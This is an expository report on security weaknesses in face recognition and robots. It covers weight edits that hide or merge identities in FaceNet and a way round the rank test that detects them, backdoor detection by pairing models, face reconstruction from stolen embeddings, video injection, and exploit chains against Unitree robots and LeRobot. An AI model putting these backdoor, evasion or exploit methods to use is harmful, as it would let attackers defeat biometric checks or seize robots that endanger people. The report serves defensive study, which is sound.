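An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Pictures of one person produce arrows that point in roughly the same direction, and different people's arrows are nearly at right angles. The attack deletes one direction from this space:

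$$W'=(I-uu^{\top})\,W$$

W is the matrix of weights in the last layer, I is the identity matrix (which leaves any vector unchanged), and u is a vector of length 1. The new weights W′ produce the same embeddings as before, but with the part along u removed.

To hide a person, the attacker sets u to the average direction of that person's embeddings, which requires only some photographs of them. Deleting this direction removes what the person's pictures had in common and leaves only the small differences between them. These differences point in all directions, so two pictures of the same person no longer match. Other people are barely affected, because an unrelated embedding has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along any one direction.

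To merge two people, the attacker sets u to the difference between their average directions, scaled to length 1. Deleting this difference makes the two averages identical. The combined group is more spread out than either person's group was, so the attacker also stretches the space by a factor of about 1.4 in the shared direction, which narrows the angles within the group.

The researchers tested this on FaceNet, an embedding model. When they hid randomly chosen people, two pictures of a hidden person failed to match 97.4% of the time, while accuracy on everyone else fell from 99.35% to 99.32%. They also hid ten celebrities in a single model, one after another. Each edit still worked at least 96.4% of the time, which suggests that several attackers could alter the same model without knowing about each other.

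Merging worked 94.8% of the time on the same standard test. It succeeded in 98.5% of comparisons between Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, so the two people don't need to look alike. On a harder test with similar-looking strangers, which requires a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 77.5%. A stricter threshold therefore gives some protection against merging, but not against hiding, which worked even better on the harder test.

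A person whose identity has been merged with someone else's could use that person's passport at an automated border gate without wearing anything on their face that they might have to remove. This is a big advantage over the attacks that Le Roux and colleagues studied. A liveness check should not reject an ordinary live face either, though Zehavi and colleagues tested only the embedding model, not a complete system. However, the attacker has to choose the people in advance, and a buyer who retrains the last layer might undo the change.

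Deleting a direction is detectable because the last layer of a normal model can produce embeddings in all 512 dimensions, while an edited one can produce only 511. A standard calculation of the matrix's rank reveals the difference. Zehavi and colleagues then found a way around their own test. The layer has more inputs than outputs, so the attacker can replace the missing dimension with a combination of inputs unrelated to the hidden person. This restores the normal rank while keeping the person hidden.

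Several later studies went back to triggers. *FIDA* (2026) trains a backdoored face model so that its response to faces with the trigger is unusually sensitive to small changes, which got it past several of the defences tested. The triggers resemble natural facial features, but the paper leaves tests with real make-up and accessories for future work. The Le Roux study covered poisoned training data and specially designed masks, but not edited weights, so it remains unclear how well weight editing works in a full pipeline.

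### Comparing two independently made models

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can run a second model from another source and see whether the two agree. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues developed a way to do this for face recognition (*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, 2024).

Two models produce different numbers for the same face, so their embeddings can't be compared directly. The researchers therefore trained a translator, which converts one model's embedding e into the other's format:

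$$e'=We+c$$

Here W is a table of weights and c is a list of numbers, both learned from pictures run through both models. About 13,000 unlabelled faces were enough, and training took seconds on a consumer graphics card. The system then calculates the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the second model's own. If a trigger makes one model's embedding match the victim while the other's still matches the impostor, the similarity drops and the system raises an alarm.

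The researchers trained copies of FaceNet with backdoors that let one particular person pass as another when a digital pattern was on their face. They paired these with clean copies of FaceNet, copies with a different backdoor, and a ready-made model from InsightFace, a public collection of face models. The results depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

| Clean pictures wrongly flagged | Missed attacks, best pairing | Missed attacks, worst pairing |
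|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.5% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 49.3% |
| 5% | 0% | 12.8% |

At the 5% setting, an office with 1,000 entries a day would get about 50 false alarms. At 1% it would get about ten, but the system would miss 22% of attacks on average. Unnervik and colleagues think that some misses happened because their backdoors were imperfect, and that a more effective backdoor would be easier to detect. This is plausible, since a perfect impersonation would make the two models disagree completely, but the researchers had no better backdoors to test it on.

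An alarm doesn't show which of the two models is at fault, and running both takes more computing power. The method also depends on the models being independent. Two products fine-tuned from the same public model could have inherited the same backdoor and agree on the wrong answer. A buyer would need to know where both models came from, which suppliers often don't disclose.

Pairing also checks only the embedding models. If the detector is backdoored, both embedding models receive the same misaligned face or printed pattern, and nobody has tested whether they would then disagree. Pairing might work better against edited weights, because the second model would still recognise someone the first no longer recognises.

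Le Roux and colleagues expect that pairing would detect the embedding backdoors in their study, but they didn't test this. They object that pairing requires at least one model known to be clean. That requirement seems too strict, because Unnervik and colleagues also detected attacks when both models had backdoors, as long as the backdoors were different.

Other researchers have looked for the trigger instead. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a method for working out which wearable object activates a compromised model. The right object was among the method's first five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) spots triggers in pictures of faces using models that process both images and text. Neither approach would find a person hidden by edited weights,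 because that attack has no trigger.

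## Face recognition: terminals, contractors and stored faces

A face recognition system can admit the wrong person or leak everyone's photographs even if nobody has tampered with its models. The models run in a terminal beside the door or on a server, and somebody has to maintain these machines. Many organisations also send pictures of faces and identity documents to outside companies, which check them and often keep copies.

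### One terminal under several names

The security company Kaspersky examined a door terminal made by ZKTeco, a Chinese manufacturer, and found 24 flaws. The terminal accepts a face, a password, an electronic pass or a QR code. Kaspersky (2024) says such terminals are common in offices, hospitals and nuclear plants.

| Class of flaw | Number | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Database injection: the terminal treats a visitor's text as a database instruction | 6 | Pass as another user, or read stored data |
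| Buffer overflow: too much data overwrites the program's memory | 7 | Run code on the terminal |
| Command injection: the terminal runs supplied text as a system command | 5 | Take full control |
| Unrestricted file writing | 4 | Add a stranger's photo, or replace programs |
| Unrestricted file reading | 2 | Copy users' photos and scrambled passwords |

The simplest attack used a QR code instead of a face. The code contained a database instruction that could make the terminal misidentify the visitor as the last person it had let in.

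Someone who could reach the terminal over the network might not need a password, because its network protocol had none by default. An administrator who set one had only a million numbers to choose from. Every program on the terminal ran with the highest privileges, so a single flaw could be enough to take it over. An intruder could then add a stranger to the list of authorised users. The face recognition model would correctly recognise the stranger, and the terminal would open the door.

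Many of the 24 flaws came from one mistake in a library that the terminal's programs used to query the database, according to *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, the full report on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist. The mistake also affects other brands, because some companies sell ZKTeco's terminals under their own names. NIST's *CVE-2023-3942 Detail* (2024), an entry in the US government's database of flaws, lists the ZKTeco ProFace X, two Smartec models "and possibly others", so an office with a Smartec terminal could easily ignore a warning about ZKTeco.

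It is unclear whether ZKTeco has fixed the flaws. Kaspersky had told the manufacturer about them before publishing its findings on 11 June 2024, but did not know whether patches existed. Three days later, ZKTeco's *System Update Notification* (2024) announced firmware updates for "minor vulnerabilities" in some terminals. The notice doesn't mention Kaspersky or identify the flaws, though the timing suggests a connection. Owners had to download the update and install it on each terminal from a USB drive, so many terminals may never have received it.

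NIST's entry, last modified in June 2026, still lists no corrected version. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-3943* (2024), which covers the buffer overflows, lists no fix or workaround from the manufacturer. These databases can be incomplete, so a fix may well exist. An owner would have to ask the seller which firmware version corrects each flaw.

ZKTeco has since published at least one clearer notice. On 1 September 2026, it warned of new flaws in its access control management programs, ZKBio CVSecurity and ZKBio CVAccess, and named the corrected versions (6.8.2 and 4.4.2) (ZKTeco, 2026).

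### Border photographs on a subcontractor's server

In 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began testing cameras that photographed people in moving cars at a border crossing in Anzalduas, Texas. CBP hired Unisys to build the system, and Unisys hired a smaller company, Perceptics, to supply and maintain the cameras. The pictures later leaked, and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security investigated how it happened in *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020).

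Perceptics employees visited the site at least three times between August 2018 and January 2019 for approved work such as replacing lenses. While there, they copied travellers' pictures onto an unencrypted USB drive, took it back to Tennessee and uploaded the pictures to a company server. CBP had not authorised this and did not know about it. Unisys found that Perceptics wanted the pictures to improve performance.

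By 13 May 2019, an attacker had broken into Perceptics' network and demanded 20 bitcoin. Perceptics didn't pay, and the attacker published more than 9,000 files. The network held about 184,000 pictures of travellers, or about 100,000 without duplicates. CBP found 19 of them on the dark web. Perceptics also had 105,000 pictures of licence plates from earlier projects, which it had obtained with permission but kept longer than the one year allowed.

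This happened even though the contracts contained all the required security clauses and Perceptics' staff had completed their privacy training. The rules required contractors to report a suspected incident within an hour, but CBP learned of the theft from a news article about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys.

CBP rejected the finding that it had failed to protect the pictures. It blamed a subcontractor that had ignored its contract, according to Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020). Perceptics' chief executive, John Dalton, wrote at HSToday that the company had acted within its contracts. The inspector general accepted that Perceptics had broken the rules but held CBP responsible for securing the equipment. Holding CBP responsible seems right, because the USB port was open and the pictures were unencrypted. CBP disabled the USB ports after the theft and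 could have done so before the pilot started.

### Identity documents at a support desk and in an archive

People who appeal against an automated decision often have to send more personal data than the original check required. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an intruder might have seen photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent for appeals about their age. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) attributes the breach to 5CA, a company that helped run its customer support. SecurityWeek reported that 5CA denied that its systems had been hacked or that it had ever handled identity documents for Discord. 5CA suggested that human error might be the cause. The companies' statements leave it unclear how the intruder got in.

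A larger breach in 2026 is better documented. IDScan.net, a company in Louisiana, checks identity documents for businesses such as entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. Staff scan a visitor's document, and the scan goes to IDScan's cloud storage. The company's *Notification of Data Security Incident* confirms that an intruder had access to part of that storage from 4 April to 2 September 2026.

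The breach became public because someone was selling the scans. Krebs on Security's *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (2026) describes a criminal website, Nexus, that offered more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The reporter, Brian Krebs, found his own licence among them. He ran an empty search, which returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million records. That fits the site's claimed total for all document types.

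IDScan's own estimate is far lower. It told state authorities that the thieves had taken at least 13 to 15 million licences, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. The investigation was continuing, so the estimate may rise. Repeated scans of the same people could also explain part of the difference, since a regular at a bar might appear in the archive dozens of times.

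### How a stolen face differs from a stolen password

People can replace a leaked password within minutes and use a different one for every account, but they have the same face at every terminal, and it changes little over the years.

On the other hand, a face isn't secret, since anyone can photograph a person in the street or download their picture from a company website. A well-designed face recognition system therefore uses a liveness check to stay secure even when an attacker has an excellent photograph of a user. A system based on a secret password doesn't need this check.

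A stolen photograph is more useful to a criminal when it comes with a name, a date of birth and a document number. The border pictures were not linked to other personal information, and CBP rated the risk to travellers as low. A licence scan contains the photograph and all three details. The scans of Krebs's licence also included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show security features that document readers check. Experts warned that forgers could use these images to make licences that pass automated checks (Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026)).

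### Stolen photographs and stolen embeddings

A thief can print a stolen photograph, use it to make a fake video, or run it through any face recognition model. A stolen embedding has fewer uses, because it works only with the model that produced it and cannot be shown to a camera.

A thief who can run the model that produced the stolen embeddings can compute embeddings for photographs from social media and look for matches, which may reveal whose faces the stolen embeddings represent. If two organisations use the same model, the thief can also find people who appear in both databases.

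The thief can also try to reconstruct the face. One method uses an image generator G, a model that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face. The thief searches for the z whose face has an embedding as close as possible to the stolen one, e:

$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\;\frac{f(G(z))\cdot e}{\lVert f(G(z))\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

Here f is the face recognition model, and the fraction is the cosine similarity that the door uses to decide on a match. A program changes z slightly, checks whether the similarity has risen and repeats this many times. The thief can instead train a second model to convert embeddings straight back into faces, producing the training data by running public photographs through f.

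Neither method recovers the original photograph, because a good embedding model discards most of the detail about lighting, background and hairstyle. The reconstruction only needs to be similar in the ways the model measures, so it can produce a match even if the person's friends would not find it a convincing likeness. Whether it also produces a match in a different model depends on how similar the two models are.

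Reconstruction is easier when a vendor uses a public embedding model, because the thief can download it. A private model gives some protection, but the thief may be able to send it pictures and record the embeddings it returns. With enough of these, the thief might train a translator like the one Unnervik and colleagues built, and use it to convert stolen embeddings into a public model's format.

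Intruders can often copy the original photographs instead of reconstructing faces from embeddings, because both are stored in the same place. The flaws in the ZKTeco terminal, for example, allowed an intruder to copy the users' photographs stored on it. Operators have a good reason to keep photographs, because switching to a new embedding model makes the old embeddings useless, and without the photographs everyone would have to enrol again.

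### Protected templates and their cost

Websites normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. The same password always gives the same hash, so the site can check a login without keeping the password itself. This doesn't work for faces, because two pictures of one person give slightly different embeddings, and a tiny difference produces a completely different hash.

A protected template is an embedding altered so that the system can still compare it but a thief can do less with it. It should be hard to turn back into the original embedding. The operator should be able to cancel it and issue a new one, and templates of the same person in different systems shouldn't match.

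One simple method rotates every embedding in its 512-dimensional space, using a secret matrix R. A rotation doesn't change the angles between embeddings:

$$(Re_1)\cdot(Re_2)=e_1^{\top}R^{\top}R\,e_2=e_1\cdot e_2$$

The system is therefore exactly as accurate as before. After a theft, the operator can switch to a new rotation without asking anyone to enrol again. But R is a key, and anyone who steals it along with the templates can reverse the rotation. An intruder with full control of a terminal could do this if the terminal stores both.

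A template that protects people even after the key leaks has to discard information, which makes matching less accurate. For example, the system could choose random directions in the embedding space and store one bit for each, recording only whether the embedding points towards or away from that direction. For two embeddings separated by an angle θ, each bit differs with probability θ/π.

Suppose that two pictures of the same person have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) and pictures of different people have a similarity of 0 (an angle of 90 degrees). The original embeddings would separate these cases perfectly. With 128-bit templates, two pictures of the same person would differ in about 43 bits on average, and pictures of different people would differ in 64. These counts vary by chance, so the two groups overlap. A system that accepted up to 53 differing bits would reject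 about 2% of genuine users and admit about 3% of strangers.

With 512 bits and a limit of 213 differences, both error rates fall below about one in 10,000. But a thief who knows the random directions can use the extra bits to better estimate the original embedding. Real faces vary more than this example assumes, so an operator would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own model.

Some forms of encryption avoid this trade-off by letting a server compare embeddings without decrypting them, but they need much more computation, and somebody still has to guard the decryption key. An office could also store each employee's embedding only on that employee's access card. Thieves would then have no central database to steal, but employees would have to carry a card, which the office often wanted to avoid.

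### False video behind the camera

A liveness check can detect a photograph or screen held up to a camera by signs such as a reflection or the edge of the paper. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false video directly into the software. The video might be an old recording of the victim or a deepfake that copies the attacker's movements in real time. No paper or screen is in view, and a good deepfake can also turn its head when prompted.

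Injection is easiest when the person being checked owns the camera. A bank that opens accounts online asks applicants to film themselves with their own phone or laptop. On a laptop, an attacker can install a program that appears as a webcam and plays any video. On a phone, they can alter the bank's app or run it on a simulated phone. At an office door, the attacker would first have to open the terminal or take control of its software. Someone with full control of the ZKTeco terminal could add their own face to the database, so they would have little reason to inject a video.

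Video injection could also make backdoored face models more dangerous. The sticky-note trigger that Le Roux and colleagues tested was much less reliable in front of a real camera than on digital images. An attacker who could inject video would not have to account for lighting or the angle of the note.

To guard against injection, the bank can require a phone that signs each recording with a key stored in protected hardware. The bank's server sends a new random number each time and the phone includes it in the signed data, so the attacker can't reuse an old recording. The server can also use the phone's security hardware to check that nobody has altered the app.

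A valid signature shows that a particular device signed the video, but not that the video came from its camera. An attacker who controls the software that passes video to the signing key can make the phone sign a fake. The phone will also sign a video of a screen held in front of its camera, so the bank still needs a liveness check. Requiring approved phones also excludes applicants who have only a laptop or an old phone, and if the bank lets them use a web browser instead, attackers can use one too.

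### Whether to outsource identity checks

Few bars or car rental firms could build a good system for detecting forged licences and deepfakes. A specialist sees far more attacks and can improve its checks for every client at once. The client may also no longer need to keep copies of documents on its own computers, which may be poorly protected.

The main objection is that one intrusion can expose the customers of many businesses. Craig Keefner, an industry analyst quoted by Krebs on Security, says IDScan has roughly 4,000 clients. People may never have heard of the company that holds their data, or may have used its client's service only once, years ago. Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database* describes a database with about a billion sensitive records from at least 26 countries, reportedly linked to IDMerit, another identity-checking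 company. IDMerit acknowledged a possible exposure but said it had found no compromise of customer data.

Pooling data doesn't necessarily increase the average loss. Suppose 4,000 businesses hold equal amounts of data and each has a 2% chance of a breach per year. About 80 would be breached in a typical year, exposing 2% of all records. If one supplier held everything and had the same 2% chance, the average annual loss would be the same, but all the records would be exposed at once, about once every 50 years. A specialist with better security could reduce that chance, but a database of millions of people also attracts more capable attackers, which could cancel out the advantage.

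An agency that keeps its data in-house still depends on outsiders to protect it. In September 2026 an attacker got into licence records held by Florida's motor vehicle agency. The attacker used the login of a local police employee who had stored it improperly on a device, according to UA.News' *Florida begins notifying DMV data breach victims*.

How much data the supplier keeps probably matters more than whether the check is outsourced. A bar needs to check that a customer is old enough, but it rarely needs to keep a copy of the licence. IDScan keeps every record by default, and customers on its Basic plan cannot change this. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers press five identity verification firms on data retention* reports that Basic costs $35 a month, while Premium, the cheapest plan with automatic deletion, costs $65 a month per device. Six members of Congress have asked IDScan and four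 other companies how long they keep personal data, with answers due by 5 January 2027.

Automatic deletion would have protected older scans in the IDScan breach, but not necessarily new ones. Krebs concluded that the thieves were copying images as they arrived. IDScan performs more than 21 million checks a month, so over 100 million probably took place during the five-month intrusion, though the thieves may not have had access to all of them. To protect new scans, the scanner would have had to check documents on the device and send only the result to the cloud.

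McConvey (2026) argues in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the breach strengthens the case for digital credentials that reveal less. For example, a government could issue a signed credential that lets a phone prove its owner is over 21 without disclosing a name, address or portrait. The bar would have no licence scan to store or send to a supplier. It would still need to check that the person holding the phone is its owner, and if it used face recognition for that, it would again have to trust a camera and the software behind it.

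## Robots: shared firmware, middleware and cloud services

An intruder who takes over a face recognition terminal can open a door, but one who takes over a robot may be able to watch through its cameras, walk it out of the building or drive it into someone. Most of the weaknesses that allow this are ordinary, such as shared keys and missing logins, but they can occur in several layers of a robot's hardware and software.

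### The layers of a robot

Inside a robot, sensors send data to computers, which send commands to motors. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, combines Unitree's own control software with free middleware, ROS 2 and DDS. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a set of libraries and tools for building a robot's behaviour from many small programs. DDS (Data Distribution Service) carries messages between those programs.

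| Layer | What it does | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Motor controllers | Turn commands into electric current for each joint | Move or disable a joint |
| Onboard computers | Handle perception, balance and planning | Read the sensors, replace programs and models, command the motors |
| ROS 2 and DDS | Carry messages between programs | Read sensor data, send false readings or movement commands |
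| Bluetooth setup | Gives the robot the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network | Move the robot to another network, or run code if the setup program has a flaw |
| Maker's cloud | Links robots to owners' accounts and delivers updates | Reach many owners' robots at once |
| Remote inference server | Runs a large control model and sends back movements | See the camera images and choose the robot's next movements |

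An intruder often enters through one layer to do damage in another. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore classify attacks by the first part of the robot that the attacker compromises, rather than by how the robot ends up misbehaving. They collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, up to 15 August 2026. Researchers had paid much more attention to attacks on perception and on the interfaces that turn a model's output into movement than to attacks on middleware and networks. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure research interest, not how often real attackers use each route.

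### Emergency stops and safety controllers

An emergency stop is most useful when it doesn't depend on the software that has failed. On many industrial robots, pressing it opens an electrical circuit and cuts power to the motors, whatever the main computer is doing. A safety controller is a separate, simpler computer that enforces a few rules, such as slowing the arm when a sensor detects a person nearby. The controller protects people from a compromised main computer only if the main computer can't reprogram it or feed it false readings.

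Software checks on the main computer lack this independence. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme, who took control of a G1 in 2026, warns that an intruder could switch off the robot's collision detection (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), enough to injure a child.

Legged robots are harder to stop safely than robot arms. An arm with brakes can hold its position when the power goes off, but a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto someone. To sit down before the power is cut, it needs working balance software, which an intruder might control. A separate computer could run a simple sitting-down routine, but it would need its own access to the motors and balance sensors.

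Safety controllers can also have flaws. In 2017, malware called Triton targeted the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Neither an emergency stop nor a safety controller prevents an intruder from listening through a robot's microphones.

### How DDS carries messages

Programs using DDS exchange data through named channels called topics. A camera program publishes pictures on one topic, and any program that needs pictures subscribes to it. The programs find one another by announcing themselves on the network, so no central server has to keep a list of them. A developer can add a second camera or replace the planning program without rewriting the rest.

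This convenience is also a security problem because DDS, by default, doesn't check the identity of programs that announce themselves. Anyone who can reach the robot's internal network can subscribe to the camera topic, or publish movement commands that the motor program can't distinguish from the real planner's.

Several companies and open-source projects make DDS products, and ROS 2 can use more than one of them. In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of flaws in six of these products. Most were mistakes in handling badly formed messages, and an attacker could use them to crash a program or, in some cases, run code. Makers could fix these in their own products, but another weakness came from how the shared protocol lets programs find each other. An attacker could send a small message containing a victim's address, and DDS programs would send much more traffic to that address.

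The copied code that Oligo Security found in AI servers had spread a mistake from one project to another. Different teams wrote the DDS products, but the products shared a weakness because they followed the same standard. A robot maker that switched DDS suppliers could have avoided some of the message-handling flaws, but not necessarily the shared weakness.

### What ROS 2's security extension protects

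ROS 2 has an optional security extension, SROS 2, that uses the security features of DDS. It gives a program a private key and a certificate, which is a statement of the program's identity signed by an authority that the robot's owner controls. A signed permissions file lists the topics the program may publish or subscribe to. Programs check one another's certificates before they exchange messages, and can encrypt them.

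With the extension properly configured, a stranger on the network can no longer read the camera topic or send movement commands. Permissions also limit the damage from a compromised program. For example, an intruder who controls only the camera program can send false pictures but can't command the motors directly. However, developers have to turn the extension on and write sensible permissions. A file that allows every program to use every topic would still keep out strangers, but it wouldn't limit what an intruder could do after taking over a program.

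The extension also can't distinguish the rightful holder of a key from a thief. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers used a compromised software package to steal the keys of a secured ROS 2 system. They could then join the system as an approved participant without breaking its cryptography, and their false commands made a small test vehicle brake, speed up or keep turning.

A thief who steals a single program's key gets only that program's permissions, but one who steals the authority's private key can create new identities with any permissions. An owner can reduce this risk by creating the keys on a separate, well-protected computer and never copying the authority's key to the robot. This only helps if the separate computer is free of the bad package, since the software that creates the keys must have access to them.

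### The LeRobot flaw

The control model may run on a different machine from the rest of the robot's software. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes an "asynchronous" mode for this in LeRobot, the company's free library for training and running such models. A client program on the robot sends camera images and other observations to a policy server, which runs the model and returns a short series of movements. The robot carries out those movements while the server calculates the next ones, so it finishes tasks about twice as fast as it would if it stopped to wait, with a similar success rate.

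The client and server exchanged some of this data as pickles, a Python format that can run commands when loaded, over a connection with no login or encryption. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could send it a malicious pickle and run commands there. The Hacker News (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-25874, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The client also unpickled the server's replies, so a hostile server could attack the robot's computer in the same way.

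A successful attacker could steal model files and passwords from the server, and might also interfere with the robots connected to it. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck confirmed the flaw on version 0.4.3. He found it ironic that the company behind safetensors had used pickle here and added comments to make a security checker ignore the dangerous lines.

Another researcher, known as chenpinji, had reported the same flaw in December 2025. The LeRobot team acknowledged it in January and said part of the code was experimental and needed to be almost completely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said secure deployment had not been a strong focus because LeRobot had mainly been a research and prototyping tool.

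That explanation is reasonable for a student with one arm on a private network, but other companies direct customers to this code. *Async Inference*, part of the manual from robot arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends LeRobot's server for slow vision-language-action models. A customer might consider the arm a finished product while running it with software that its developers considered experimental.

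### Whether version 0.6.0 fixed it

The LeRobot team planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July 2026. The available records don't show whether that version included the fix.

MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists every version up to 0.5.1 as affected. It links to a proposed code change but doesn't label it as a patch. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), last modified nine days after version 0.6.0 came out, also gives 0.5.1 as the last affected version and lists no fixed one. This doesn't necessarily mean that 0.6.0 is safe. The official record already had the same limit in June, before 0.6.0 existed, so the limit may only reflect which versions were available then.

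Hugging Face's release announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this flaw. The omission is weak evidence of whether the flaw was fixed, because the announcement covers only the main changes and refers readers to separate release notes. Hugging Face had released version 0.7.0 by November 2026, and the description on its package page doesn't mention the flaw either.

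Anyone running a policy server could check whether their version still unpickles messages from the network. Until they know, it is safest to let only the robot's own computer connect. In the official record, a CISA assessment from April 2026 lists demonstration code for the flaw but no attacks on real users.

To support robots from other makers, LeRobot also automatically loads any installed package whose name begins with a particular prefix, such as "lerobot_robot_". This saves users from registering each package by hand, but it could give a malicious package with a plausible name another chance to run, even if the user never selected the robot it claimed to support.

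### UniPwn: one key for every robot

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an exploit that could take over Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) says that, as far as the magazine knew, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

The attack used the Bluetooth connection through which owners set up a new robot's Wi-Fi. The robot encrypted messages on this connection, but every unit used the same built-in keys, which Makris had published in July. To authorise a sender, the robot only tested whether they could encrypt a fixed word with those keys, so anyone who had extracted the keys from one robot could pass the test on all the others.

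The robot also used the network name and password it received in a system command without checking them, so an attacker could enter text that the robot would run as further commands. Those commands ran with root privileges, which give complete control of the computer. Makris and Finisterre's published example only restarted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could install a program that copied data and blocked future updates.

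Fixing either weakness would have made the attack much less useful. If each robot had its own key, an attacker would have had to obtain each target's key. If the robot had handled the text safely, someone with the shared key could still have switched the robot to another Wi-Fi network, but could not have run commands this way.

Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids had the same flaw because they share software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, traces the firmware of all Unitree models to one codebase, MIT Cheetah, which has since split into two main branches. A buyer who owned both a Unitree robot dog and a Unitree humanoid could therefore lose both to one attack. The flaw did not necessarily come from MIT, since Unitree could have added the Wi-Fi setup later.

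### Update files that anyone could alter

In February 2026 the security group AHA! published another weakness that Makris had found, this time in Unitree's firmware updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that Unitree encrypted the update files with a key that anyone could reconstruct by combining information in each file with information in the robot's update program.

The encryption is symmetric, so the same key encrypts and decrypts a file. Each robot must be able to calculate the key to read an update, and anyone who copies that calculation can also produce a file that the robot will accept. Each file also contains a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one.

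A digital signature would solve this problem because it uses one key to sign and another to check the signature. Unitree would sign updates with a private key that never left the company, and the robots would contain only the public key for checking them. Someone who took a robot apart could read the public key but couldn't use it to sign an altered update.

An attacker could use an altered update to replace the robot's whole operating system, destroy the machine or install a backdoor that later updates wouldn't remove. However, they would first have to get the file onto the robot, and AHA! knew of no public way to do this without the owner's knowledge. AHA! rated the severity 7.8 out of 10, assuming that the attacker has local access and that a user takes some action. Hobbyists can use the same weakness to modify robots they own.

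Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, found that Unitree's G1 also had recoverable keys. The robot encrypted its configuration files in two layers but used fixed keys, which allowed him to decrypt the files on another computer.

### UniBLEed: Bluetooth, cloud and firmware together

Laflamme studied the G1 for about three months and, on 27 August 2026, published two ways to take it over, together known as UniBLEed. Both gave him root privileges on the G1 EDU version.

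INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes an attack that works over a network. One service passed outside messages into the robot's internal DDS system without requiring a login. The robot's chatbot also accepted uploaded files without properly checking their names, so an attacker could save a file in a folder whose contents another service trusted and ran. The attacker could then use DDS messages to make that service run the file. The attack was possible because each program depended on another to block outsiders, and none did.

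The other attack starts over Bluetooth. By this time the G1 no longer relied on the simple check that UniPwn had defeated. A nearby phone could request an encrypted copy of the robot's key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. This design is sounder because taking apart a robot would not reveal the cloud's private key. But the cloud decrypted the robot's key for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the robot belonged to that account.

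Laflamme could therefore obtain the key to somebody else's robot and use it to change the Wi-Fi settings. The program handling those settings had two further flaws. It copied text into a configuration file without sanitizing it, which let him connect the robot to his own network. It also had a buffer overflow, which let him run code with root privileges. To make the overflow work reliably, he used the network attack to find where the Bluetooth program was in the robot's memory.

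UniBLEed combined more weaknesses than UniPwn and required more skill, but both attacks went through the Wi-Fi settings. In both, the robot's software treated text that an attacker could supply as trusted. Between the two disclosures, Unitree had strengthened access controls for these settings but had not made the software that processed them safe.

### How Unitree responded

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They made little progress, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published UniPwn, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to users. Makris had also had a bad experience reporting an earlier problem with the Go1 robot dog.

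AHA! published the update weakness without first notifying Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. Its reluctance is understandable after what had happened to Makris, who supplied the finding. But AHA! also released a program for opening and altering the update files, so owners faced the risk before Unitree could reduce it.

Laflamme's experience was much better. Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud by early August, about two months after his report, and paid him $5,000. According to Paganini, Laflamme described the cooperation as close to ideal. This suggests a private report about the update files might have worked too, although AHA! couldn't have known that in February.

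| | UniPwn | CVE-2026-1442 | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Main weakness | Shared keys and unchecked text | Recoverable key for update files | Missing cloud ownership check, plus flaws in the robot |
| Access needed | Bluetooth range | A way to install an altered update | Bluetooth range or the robot's network |
| Unitree's response | Stopped replying, then announced fixes after publication | Had no advance notice | Fixed the cloud check and paid the researcher |

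Unitree made the cloud repair quickly because it could do so on its own servers, without waiting for owners. Flaws in the robot itself require new firmware, which each owner has to install. In *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), The Hacker News could not verify any firmware version that stopped either attack. Owners therefore didn't know which version to install, much like the owners of ZKTeco's face terminals.

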